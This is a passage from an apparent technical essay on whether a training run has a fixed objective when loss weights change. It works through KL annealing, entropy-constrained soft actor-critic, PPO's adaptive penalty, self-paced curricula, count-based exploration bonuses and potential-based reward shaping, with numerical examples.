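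Cyclical schedules complicate this view. *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (Fu et al., 2019) raises the weight on the KL term to 1, holds it there, drops it back to 0 and repeats the pattern several times, so that each new cycle can start from the informative codes learned in the last one. The run therefore returns more than once to a loss it had already left, and each reset can undo some of its progress on the evidence lower bound.

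A defender of the view can accept that a means may involve a detour, as in Pathak and Paffenroth's method, where $\lambda$ sometimes has to fall before it can rise. But the final loss a run uses may not be one that anybody intended. If the power fails halfway up the third ramp, the last loss has a weight of 0.5. Two runs may also share the same seed, data and schedule for 10,000 steps before their schedules diverge toward different final losses. Until then their parameters and gradients are identical, yet on this view they have been pursuing different objectives all along. The defender has to reply that the schedule belongs to the run, so the two runs differ as two trains on the same track do when they are bound for different cities. That reply is coherent, but it means that the runs' objectives differ during the shared steps only because of what their schedules specify for later.

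Warm-up also raises the problem of ties between optima. If the decoder is powerful enough to model the data perfectly without the code, a collapsed model attains the highest possible value of the bound, and a model that uses its code can at best equal it. Developers who want useful codes then prefer an optimum that uses the code to a collapsed one with the same final loss, and the early losses help determine which one they get.

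### When several optima tie

Policies have the same problem. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the best policies under a KL penalty converge to a single policy as the penalty's coefficient goes to zero, provided that at least one optimal policy has a finite divergence from the reference. Among the policies with the highest reward, the limit is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The penalty therefore still determines which optimum the run approaches, even though it vanishes from the loss.

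Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question. Under the reference model, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and the two correct ones have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. With a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the wrong answer's probability does too, and the correct answers keep their ratio of three to one, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. If an entropy bonus goes to zero instead, each correct answer ends at 0.5. Both schedules end with only the task reward, and the two policies are equally good under it.

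The effect is less obvious over several steps. In one example, a policy first goes left or right and then chooses between two actions. Both actions earn 1 after going left, but only one of them does after going right, and the other earns nothing. Three of the four paths are therefore optimal, and both first moves are equally good. With a uniform reference policy, the annealed limit gives each optimal path a probability of one third, so the policy goes left two thirds of the time. At a small temperature $\alpha$, going left is worth only about $0.69\,\alpha$ more than going right, and this advantage vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches zero. But the policy divides the advantage by $\alpha$ when it turns values into probabilities, so the preference for going left remains.

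Jhaveri and colleagues propose removing it by temperature decoupling. Their algorithm estimates action values at a much lower temperature than the policy's, for instance at $\alpha^2$. The difference in value then shrinks faster than the policy can magnify it, and the limiting policy goes left and right equally often. In one state of a three-state numerical test, ordinary annealing concentrated on a single action, while the decoupled version chose equally often between two equally good actions.

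Defenders of the final-objective view can treat such differences as irrelevant, since all these policies maximise the final objective. They can also refine the objective to say that the run seeks the highest reward and, among the policies that achieve it, the one closest to the reference. This version predicts more, at least in the small problems that the theorem covers. But it includes a preference for staying near the reference, and no such term remains in the loss at the end of the run.

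## The view that a fixed objective lies behind changing weights

Some coefficients change during training because the algorithm is solving for them. The developer states a problem that stays the same throughout the run, and the right weight for one term of the loss is an unknown in that problem, like the policy's parameters. On this view, the run's objective is to solve the fixed problem, and the changing losses are steps in solving it.

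Nobody seems to have argued for this view as a general account of training runs, so it too has to be reconstructed, in this case from two separate literatures, one on constraints in reinforcement learning and one on curricula that select examples based on the learner's own losses.

### An entropy floor and its multiplier

Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for robots. In its first version, developers had to pick a temperature by hand for every task. In the version from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the developer instead sets a minimum entropy $h$, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose entropy is at least $h$.

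For the familiar choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, where $p$ is the probability of the good action, the problem is

$$\max_p\; p \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(p) \ge h$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\alpha \ge 0$, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\alpha) = p + \alpha\,[H(p) - h]$$

For any given $\alpha$, the term $-\alpha h$ does not depend on $p$, so the best $p$ maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, and the multiplier is therefore the temperature. Setting the slope to zero gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\alpha}$, the same condition as for a hand-set temperature, but now the constraint determines $\alpha$.

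If the floor is 0.5 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), the entropy falls to the floor when $p$ is about 0.80. The log-odds are then 1.39, so the temperature is $1/1.39$, or about 0.72. The temperature is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the floor is lowered. Lowering the floor from 0.50 to 0.49 raises that reward by about 0.0072, which is 0.72 times the change.

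The algorithm doesn't know the price in advance, so it adjusts the temperature after measuring the entropy:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \lambda\,[H - h]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes the same behaviour: the temperature rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is more random than the target. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the policy reaches its optimum for the current temperature before each adjustment. At a temperature of 1 the entropy is 0.58, so the temperature falls to 0.92. At a temperature of 0.5 the entropy is 0.37, so the temperature rises to 0.63. Two runs with these starting values follow different losses, one cooling and the other warming, and both end with a temperature of 0.72 and a policy that picks the good action 80% of the time.

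That convergence is the best evidence for the view. The two runs have the same objective under the robustness test, because both return to the same policy after a disturbance to the temperature, although their losses alone would suggest opposite aims.

The policy that solves the constrained problem also does not depend on the units of the reward. If both rewards are ten times larger, the policy that meets the floor still picks the good action 80% of the time, and the temperature settles at 7.2. With the temperature fixed at 0.72, the policy would pick the good action more than 99.999% of the time. Haarnoja and colleagues gave this sensitivity to reward scale as a reason for automating the temperature, because the size of the rewards varies between tasks and grows as the policy improves.

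### From two actions to a robot

When there are many states, Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the policy's average entropy across them, because they consider forcing the entropy to 0.5 in every state a poor solution. The policy can then be random where the actions hardly differ and decisive where they differ a lot. Suppose the policy meets two states equally often, and the better action is ahead by 1 in the first and by 0.1 in the second. Requiring an average entropy of at least 0.5 gives a single temperature of about 0.44. The policy picks the better action 91% of the time in the first state and 56% in the second, with entropies of 0.31 and 0.69.

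The full derivation covers an episode with several time steps and sets a minimum average entropy for each. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best policy and the multiplier for each step in turn. Solving this recursion exactly gives the best policy under the constraint. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a companion paper on training a robot to walk, contains the same derivation.

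The algorithm that people run departs from the derivation. It uses one temperature for all time steps and takes a single gradient step on the policy before each temperature adjustment, instead of finding the optimum. Such shortcuts provably converge for convex problems. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks aren't convex but report that the method works in practice. In simulated robot tasks, with five seeds for each, the automatic temperature did well in every environment without the separate tuning that the fixed-temperature version received. These scores show that the method trains robots well, but not that the final policy was the best one above the floor.

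Even in the exact case, the policy moves up the Lagrangian while the temperature moves down it, so there is no single loss that both minimise. The Lagrangian itself stays fixed, as does the point where neither can improve on its own. If the run has a fixed objective, it is the constrained problem rather than the Lagrangian.

Developers also modify the method in ways that change the problem. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow a pipeline, uses a target entropy of −1.8 and keeps the temperature from falling below 0.018. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because a probability density can exceed 1.) The limit makes no difference if the multiplier needed to meet the target is above 0.018. If the multiplier needed is lower, the temperature stops at the limit, the policy remains more random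 than the target specifies, and the run instead solves a problem with a fixed entropy bonus.

### Entropy over a whole trajectory

The form of the loss doesn't determine the problem behind it. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, keep the reward plus a temperature-weighted entropy bonus but change the rule that sets the temperature. Their constraint applies to the total over a trajectory:

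$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big] = H_{\mathrm{budget}}$$

They criticize soft actor-critic on two points. Its estimates of an action's value include future entropy bonuses, so they go out of date whenever the temperature changes. Its temperature rule uses only the entropy of the current step, although a random action now may lead to states where randomness reduces reward. Their algorithm therefore trains separate value estimates for future reward and future entropy, neither of which contains the temperature. The policy update combines them, and the temperature update compares the predicted total entropy with the budget.

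In their formulation, the entropy bonus appears in both the objective and the constraint. Every policy that satisfies the constraint has the same total entropy, so at a given temperature the bonus adds the same amount to each and doesn't affect which is best. The problem reduces to finding the highest reward for a fixed total entropy.

Zhan's algorithm differs less from soft actor-critic than Zhan and colleagues suggest. They say that existing methods impose a uniform entropy target on all states, but Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average entropy precisely so that it can differ between states. A discounted sum of entropies is also a weighted average of the entropy per step, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. In practice, the two methods differ in how they adjust the temperature. Soft actor-critic uses the policy's entropy averaged over stored experience, while Zhan's algorithm also predicts,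 from each stored state, how much entropy the current policy will go on to produce.

They tested the algorithm on eight simulated control tasks, with five runs each, and it matched or beat the seven others they compared it with. On Humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions, the average return rose from 10,829 for the algorithm they started from to 12,542. Their ablations suggest that about 626 of the 1,713 gain came from using a lower entropy target in the old method, 331 from separating the two value estimates and 756 from the trajectory constraint. These shares are approximate because the standard deviations are between 240 and 400.

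Zhan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the return that rises as the entropy budget falls. A smaller budget therefore allows a better policy but doesn't guarantee that the run will find one. In the experiments, the return on Humanoid rose and then fell as they reduced the budget. The method solves for the temperature, but the developer still has to choose the budget, which sets how much randomness the solution should contain. Zhan and colleagues used twenty times the usual negative target for Humanoid and Walker2d, and the usual target elsewhere.

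### KL penalties with a target

PPO, which is designed to keep successive policies close together, has a version with an adaptive KL penalty. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) start from TRPO, which improves an estimate of the reward while limiting the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. They replace the limit with a penalty of weight $\beta$ and measure the divergence $d$ after each update. They halve $\beta$ if $d$ is below the target divided by 1.5 and double it if $d$ is above 1.5 times the target.

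This is close to the multiplier method. The weight rises when the step breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare, only by factors of two instead of small amounts. Take the two-action choice again, with exact rewards, an even split at the start, an initial weight of 1 and a target of 0.01:

| Update | $\beta$ | Probability of the good action afterwards | Divergence of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
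| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.006 |

After the sixth update the weight falls to 1, then approaches zero as the policy becomes nearly certain and has less distance left to move. This agrees with the theory of multipliers, in which a constraint that no longer restricts the solution has a multiplier of zero.

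But the weight belongs to a new problem at each update, because the reference is always the latest policy. Like the step penalty with weight $\kappa$ in the previous section, the limit controls only the size of each step. The only objective that persists through the run is the task reward, so PPO's adaptive penalty supports the final-objective view better than the view that a fixed objective lies behind the changing weights.

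Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven simulated robots with three seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the target, and a fixed penalty scored between 0.62 and 0.72. Clipping, another way to remove the incentive for large changes, reached 0.82. In this test, an adaptive weight therefore did little better than a well-chosen constant one.

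With a reference that doesn't move, the constrained reading fits much better. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) adapts the coefficient for language models so that the policy stays near a chosen divergence from the initial model. Each update changes the weight by at most 4%. *PowerGenie* (2026), on a system that designs electronic power converters, does the same with a frozen reference model and the rule

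$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\, e^{\,k\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}} - D_{\mathrm{target}})}$$

within an upper and a lower limit, where $k$ sets the speed of adjustment. Here a single problem covers the whole run: maximise the reward without moving more than $D_{\mathrm{target}}$ from the reference. If the reference picks the good action 20% of the time and the target is 0.5 nats, the best policy picks it 66% of the time, and the weight that produces this policy is about 0.49. A run that starts with too strong a penalty will relax it and one that starts with too weak a penalty will strengthen it, provided that the weight it needs lies between the two limits.

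### Examples chosen by their own losses

A self-paced curriculum leaves the ordering of examples to the learner. At each stage the algorithm trains on the examples that the model already fits well, and a threshold $\lambda$ that rises during the run admits harder ones. (From here on, $\lambda$ is this threshold.) With $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$ under model parameters $w$, and $v_i$ for the weight of that example, the hard version of the rule solves

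$$\min_{w,\;v_i\in[0,1]}\; \sum_i \big[\,v_i\,\ell_i(w) - \lambda v_i\,\big]$$

Including an example adds its loss to the objective, and the term $-\lambda v_i$ subtracts $\lambda$. The best weight is therefore 1 for examples whose loss is below $\lambda$ and 0 for the rest. The algorithm alternates between setting the weights by this rule and training the model on the weighted examples.

The weighted loss changes each time the weights do. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved that the procedure nevertheless descends a single loss as long as the threshold stays put. They call it latent because it appears nowhere in the algorithm. Each example contributes

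$$F_\lambda(\ell) = \int_0^{\ell} v_\lambda(u)\,du$$

where $v_\lambda(u)$ is the weight that the rule gives to an example with loss $u$. For the hard rule, the weight is 1 up to the threshold and 0 beyond it, so the integral is $\min(\ell,\lambda)$. An example counts at its full loss until it reaches the threshold and at a constant $\lambda$ from there on.

The proof uses majorization-minimization, a technique that minimises an awkward function by repeatedly minimising a simpler one that lies on or above it. The weight falls as the loss grows, so $F_\lambda$ rises ever more slowly and lies on or below each of its tangent lines. If $\ell'$ is the current loss on an example, then

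$$F_\lambda(\ell) \;\le\; F_\lambda(\ell') + v_\lambda(\ell')\,(\ell - \ell')$$

The right side touches the left at $\ell=\ell'$. The weights are the slopes of these lines. Minimising the sum of the lines over $w$ also minimises the weighted loss, because everything else on the right is constant. A step that lowers the sum must lower the latent loss by at least as much, since the latent loss equals the sum before the step and can't exceed it afterwards.

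Suppose three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 3. At a threshold of 1, the weights are 1, 1 and 0, and the latent loss is $0.2+0.9+1=2.1$. If training on the first two examples changes the losses to 0.1, 0.6 and 3.6, the latent loss falls to 1.7, because the increase on the third example has no effect. At a threshold of 4, all three examples have weight 1, and the same step raises the latent loss from 4.1 to 4.3.

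The slope of $F_\lambda$ is the weight, so the gradient of the latent loss equals the gradient of the weighted loss whenever the weights are up to date. If the thresholds are fixed and the algorithm updates the weights at every gradient step, it follows both a changing series of weighted losses and one unchanging latent loss. Both descriptions of the run therefore pass the local test for what a run pursues.

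A run can keep lowering a loss without reaching a minimum of it. Ma, Liu and Meng (2017) pointed out in *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* that the earlier proof shows only that the latent loss never rises. They proved that any point the run keeps returning close to is a critical point of the latent loss, where the loss is flat but not necessarily at a minimum. Their theorem requires weights that change continuously, so it excludes the hard rule, whose weights jump from 1 to 0. It also requires each round of training to come close to the exact minimum of the weighted loss, with errors that add up to a finite total, and few neural-network runs meet that condition.

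### When the threshold rises

A self-paced curriculum is meant to raise the threshold, and the proof stops applying when it does. Meng and colleagues themselves say that the latent loss changes gradually as the threshold grows, suppressing large losses less and less. In the limit it becomes the ordinary loss.

Raising the threshold can move the lowest point of the latent loss. In the earlier task of fitting one number $\theta$ to the data 1, 1, 1 and 5 with squared error, a threshold of 10 gives a latent loss of 10 at $\theta=1$, where the loss on the point at 5 is capped at the threshold, and 12 at $\theta=2$, where every point counts in full. The best answer is therefore 1, but it becomes 2 once the threshold passes 12. A run that has settled at 1 stays there until the threshold exceeds 16, because the loss on the last point is 16 there and the point has zero weight until then. Between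 12 and 16, the run sits in a minimum of the latent loss that is no longer the lowest one.

Making the threshold $\lambda$ a variable in a fixed objective does not explain its gradual rise during training, so the pacing has to come from somewhere else. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory*, show that the original self-paced objective equals the latent loss plus a term that depends only on the threshold. For the hard rule with three examples, this term is $-3\lambda$. Examples with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 3 therefore give a total of $2.1-3=-0.9$ at a threshold of 1 and $4.1-12=-7.9$ at a threshold of 4. An algorithm that also minimised this total over $\lambda$ would immediately raise the threshold without limit. Without the extra term, it would lower the threshold to zero and ignore all the data.

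In practice the developer sets the threshold. Liu and colleagues describe two common recipes. One starts with a threshold that admits about half of the examples and then raises it, and the other raises the admitted share directly. In *GAGA*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe the stopping point as "non-trivial to determine". Their algorithm computes the solutions for a whole range of thresholds, which treats self-paced learning as a family of problems, one for each threshold, and leaves the choice among them for later.

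A run that stops at a finite threshold has a final objective that ignores the worst-fitting examples. This can help when those examples have wrong labels, and Meng and colleagues give it as the reason that self-paced learning copes with noise. Their experiment gives mixed support. They trained detectors for 239 categories on 91,223 videos with unreliable automatic labels, starting with a tenth of the examples and freezing the threshold after about 100 iterations. Plain self-paced learning reached a mean average precision of 0.414, compared with 0.469 for ordinary training on all the videos. A version that also used prior knowledge about which groups of videos had reliable labels reached 0.533.

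### Schedules with no fixed problem behind them

This view fails most clearly for a hand-written decay. When a scheduler lowers an entropy coefficient along a straight line, as HiGFRL does, nothing that happens in the run can change the coefficient. One can still work out which entropy floor would have produced each value. In the two-action example, temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to floors of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.0005. The decay is then a series of constrained problems with ever lower floors, and no single problem produces all of the coefficient's values.

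Even these floors depend on the reward scale. If both rewards are multiplied by ten, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a floor of 0.0005 instead of 0.58. A developer who sets the decay in advance chooses a series of temperatures without knowing how much entropy they will produce. The same goes for a KL weight that drops at fixed steps and for a curriculum that moves to harder tasks on a preset schedule. Such schedules may still serve a final objective. An entropy target that the developer lowers during training is in the same category, even if an exact multiplier method tracks it, because the problem changes with the target. Including the training step in the state would give every schedule a fixed rule, but that alone wouldn't give the run a fixed problem to solve.

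A target in the schedule doesn't guarantee a fixed objective either. The image-model run of Baran and colleagues has an entropy target, but it doesn't solve for the coefficient that would meet it. A multiplier method accumulates corrections, so the coefficient keeps rising as long as the entropy is too low. In the image-model rule, the correction depends only on the current gap between the entropy and its target, so the coefficient returns to its scheduled value as the gap closes. If that value is too low to hold the entropy at the target, the entropy settles below that target.

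In the two-action example, a rule of the same form with a base coefficient of 0.5, a target of 0.5 nats and the correction $e^{3(0.5-H)}$ settles at a temperature of about 0.60 and an entropy of 0.44 nats. The policy picks the good action 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the policy that meets the target and 88% with no correction. The result depends on the base coefficient as well as the target, and here a time-based schedule sets the base coefficient.

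## Exploration bonuses as one objective over the whole learning history

An exploration bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, falls during a run even though no developer scheduled the decrease and no constraint sets the bonus's size. If the state includes the visit counts, one formula for the reward covers the whole run. This is another way to find a fixed objective behind a changing loss, which here is to maximize the total of task reward and bonuses over the whole learning history.

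The bonus part of that total has a simple form. Without discounting, $n$ visits to a state earn

$$g(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \approx 2\sqrt{n} - 1.46$$

The bonuses in a run add up to the sum of $g(N(s))$ over the states, which is a fixed function of the final counts, whatever the order of the visits. Suppose a learner has 200 visits to divide between two states. An even split gives a total bonus of 37.2, a split of 150 to 50 gives 35.8, and a split of 199 to 1 gives 27.8. Because $g$ flattens as $n$ grows, each further visit to a state adds a smaller bonus, so a learner that maximised the total would spread its visits evenly.

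### Counts that the learner cannot see

Researchers call such bonuses non-stationary, meaning that the reward for the same behaviour drifts, even though the formula never changes. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) traces the drift to missing information, using the example of an environment whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps. If action A gives a reward of 1 only at odd steps and action B gives 1 only at even steps, a policy without access to the time step must use the same probabilities at every step, and it averages 0.5 per step whatever those probabilities are. Under the same reward rule, a policy whose input includes whether the step is odd or even can average 1.

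A count bonus has the same structure, with the table of visit counts in place of the odd or even step. The algorithm has to keep the counts in order to compute the bonus, but ordinarily it doesn't pass them to the policy. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add them to the state:

$$\hat s_t = \big(s_t,\; N_t\big), \qquad b(\hat s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_t(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $N_t$ is the whole table of counts and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The reward is now a fixed function of the enlarged state, and a policy can act on that state. Suppose two levers give no reward except a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Over four pulls, a policy that doesn't receive the counts does best by choosing each lever with equal probability, which earns 3.27 on average. A policy that receives the counts pulls each lever twice and earns 3.41.

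The construction works only if the added quantities can be updated using just the latest transition. Counts meet this condition because each visit adds one to a single entry. The counts must also be the only thing hidden from the learner. If something else is hidden too, adding the counts makes the reward more predictable, but the problem is still only partly observable. For simplicity, the derivation replaces the task reward with the bonus. Some of the tests use both rewards, and in those tests the agents that received the counts generally did better.

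The same method works for other bonuses if one can identify the changing quantities that determine the bonus and add them to the state. For a reward that favours states unlikely under a Gaussian fitted to past states, these are the Gaussian's mean and variance. For a curiosity reward, they are all the weights of the prediction network, which makes the state very large. Even counts enlarge the state greatly. Ten locations with counts from 0 to 100 give about $10^{21}$ combinations of current location and counts, so no learner will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to generalise across a large set of states better than they cope with a drifting reward.

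### A learning algorithm as a policy

Counts summarise the learner's past. Putting the entire past into the state gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment, with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.) The idea dates from the 1950s, and *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) applies it to exploration bonuses and other added rewards.

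The learner does not know which environment $M$ it is in, only a prior $p(M)$, the probability of each candidate. From here on, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, meaning every state, action and reward so far. The state of the larger process is the pair $(s_t, h_t)$, and its reward is the expected reward given what the history reveals about $M$. A learning algorithm, whatever happens inside it, takes a history and returns an action. It is therefore a policy of the larger process, written $\bar\pi$, and its score is

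$$J(\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{M,\bar\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This is the return earned during learning. Early mistakes lower it, and a good final policy raises it only through the rewards the policy still has time to collect.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each bite is worth 21. A nearby bush has food worth 150 a bite with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing. Moving between the plants costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth $21/0.05 = 420$. The alternative is to move to the bush, take one bite, and then stay or return depending on the result:

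$$-5 + 0.95\Big[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\Big(0 - 5\cdot 0.95 + 0.95^2\cdot 420\Big)\Big] \approx 600$$

The best algorithm therefore looks at the bush, even though it finds nothing there nine times out of ten. The calculation includes the caterpillar's later change of mind, so an optimal algorithm has to account for its own future learning when it plans.

If the discount factor is 0.8, staying is worth 105 and looking is worth 100.5. The algorithm with the highest score then never visits the bush, so one time in ten it eats the weed for life although the bush has far better food. An objective over the whole learning history can thus favour a run that ends with a worse policy, if the expected loss from searching for a better one exceeds the expected gain. A run that optimised only its final objective would not take that loss into account.

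### Information and opportunity

The value of being in state $s$ with history $h$ splits into two parts. If $V^*$ is the value under the best algorithm and $h_0$ is the history at the start, then

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} \;+\; \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The value of opportunity is the value of a place to a learner that has not yet found out anything. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is 600 for the weed and 637 for the bush. The value of information is the change in that value due to the learner's history. A caterpillar on the weed that knows there is food in the bush expects a return of 2,845, so its value of information is 2,245. If it knows that the bush is empty, it expects 420, and the value of information is −180 because it can no longer hope to find food there. The average of these two values of information,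 weighted by probability, is +62.5.

Lidayan and colleagues argue that added rewards make up for values that ordinary learning algorithms estimate badly. Count bonuses, prediction errors and entropy bonuses stand in for the value of information. A reward for approaching a known goal stands in for the value of opportunity when the algorithm starts with no estimate that the goal is worth reaching. This distinction also explains how bonuses can fail. A television showing static produces prediction errors for as long as the learner watches, but nothing on the screen helps it get more task reward, so the bonus stays high even though the value of information is zero.

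On this reading, the objective is the task reward earned over the whole learning history, and the bonus is a rough substitute for part of that reward. This differs from maximizing the sum of task reward and bonuses. A learner could score well on the sum and badly on the task, because it would earn bonuses for spreading its visits evenly across states even when one state is much better than the rest. Whether the two objectives agree depends on the form of the added reward, and researchers worked this out first for added rewards that don't change.

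### Added rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential $\Phi(s)$, any function that gives each state a number, such as its closeness to a goal. The learner receives the discounted change in potential at each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$, the discounted payments are

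$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the total after $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term vanishes as $T$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. All policies start from the same state, so the added reward changes all their returns by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles collected more progress reward on every lap, whereas potential-based rewards without discounting would add up to zero over a lap.

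Ng and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any other form of added reward can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, so using it safely requires knowing more about the environment. Tasks that end need one more condition, because the term with $\gamma^T$ remains when the episode ends. If a ten-step episode can end in a state with potential 5 or 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the learner gains 1.74 by choosing the ending with the higher potential. Developers avoid this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

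The added reward can still change how fast a run learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives this reward with one that doesn't but uses the potential as its initial estimate of each action's value. Both make the same updates throughout, and for many ways of choosing actions, they behave identically. Even then, the local test for a run's objective would assign them different objectives because their rewards differ.

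### Potentials that change during the run

A bonus that responds to experience needs a potential that changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that earlier proofs assumed a fixed one. Their version pays

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The potential added to the reward when the learner arrives in a state is the same number subtracted when it leaves, so the sum cancels as before and again leaves $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. This cancellation depends on using the correct time indices. Suppose the potential of a room drops from 1 to 0 while the learner walks into it, and ignore discounting. With the correct indices, the learner gains 0 on entering and loses 0 on leaving. If the algorithm uses the old potential on arrival, the learner gains 1 on entering and still loses 0 on leaving, so it ends up with a net reward of 1 from a room that may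 be worthless. The correct version keeps the task's best policies, though Wiewiora's equivalence with a different starting point no longer holds.

Bahrpeyma explains that for the result to apply, the state must be enlarged to include whatever the potential depends on, whether that is the training step, the counts, or the learner's own weights or stored data. He warns that a proof about such an enlarged process doesn't show that the best policy in the original environment is unchanged.

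### Two theorems about histories

Lidayan and colleagues define the potential on the whole history:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

Their first theorem shows that an added reward of this form never changes which learning algorithm earns the highest return during learning, and that any other form changes it for some set of possible environments. The added reward must be left out of the history because it carries no information about the environment. The theorem applies most directly to meta-learning, in which an outer training process improves a learning algorithm by running it in many environments. The outer process receives the added reward, but the inner algorithm doesn't.

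The theorem's cancellation works only if $\gamma^t\Phi(h_t)$ goes to zero, as it does for any bounded potential. The definition omits this condition and puts no limit on the size of $\Phi$. Without a limit, every added reward has the required form, because one can build the potential step by step with $\Phi(h_t) = [F(h_t)+\Phi(h_{t-1})]/\gamma$. For example, take a bonus of 1 for every pull of a worthless lever, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The potential built this way reaches about 3,360 after 100 pulls. Discounted back to the start, it is worth 19.9, which equals the discounted sum of the bonuses. This last term of the sum never vanishes, so the learner has an incentive to keep pulling.

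Their second theorem is about ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy in one environment. It requires a potential that is bounded and never falls during training. Over an episode of $T$ steps that begins at training step $t$, a policy's return with the added reward is

$$G'_t = G - \Phi(h_t) + \gamma^T\,\Phi(h_{t+T})$$

where $G$ is its return on the task. The potential at the start of the episode is the same for every policy, so only the last term can favour one policy over another. A bounded quantity that never falls must level off. For any small number $\epsilon$ there is therefore a training step after which the remaining growth is below $\epsilon$, and from then on a policy that maximises the return with the added reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best return on the task.

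This is weaker than the result for fixed potentials. It doesn't cover the early part of the run or give the step at which the guarantee begins, and it assumes that the algorithm finds a policy that maximises the return with the added reward. Episodes must also have the same length, or the learner must receive all at once the added reward it misses when an episode ends early. The number of distinct states visited so far satisfies the theorem in a finite environment, but the plain bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$ doesn't, because its total grows without limit. Lidayan and colleagues also show how to rebuild a curiosity reward from potentials, using the prediction network's best accuracy so far partly in place of its current error.

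### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Their meta-learning experiment uses a bandit, a choice among arms with unknown chances of paying out. One of two arms, picked at random, pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The inner learner, a recurrent neural network, gets ten pulls per game, and the outer process trains it over many games. Without any added reward, the network gradually learns to stop switching arms too much.

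Lidayan and colleagues then set the potential to the number of times the learner had pulled the first arm that gave a reward. The network learned to exploit sooner and still converged to the best strategy. When they gave the same number directly as a reward, the network stuck to that arm too often and never reached the best result. One in ten wins on a first pull comes from the worse arm. Switching to the better arm then gains 0.8 in expected reward per pull, but pulling the same arm again raises the bonus by 1 at that step and every later one, so the bonus outweighs the gain from switching. These results are averages over ten random seeds in a very small game.

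The lever experiment shows how a changing bonus can stop influencing a run without disappearing. There are 100 levers and one state. One lever pays 10 and the rest pay nothing, with $\gamma=0.9$. The potential is the number $n$ of different levers tried so far, so a pull earns an added reward of

$$\text{new lever: } 0.9(n+1)-n = 0.9-0.1n, \qquad \text{old lever: } 0.9n-n = -0.1n$$

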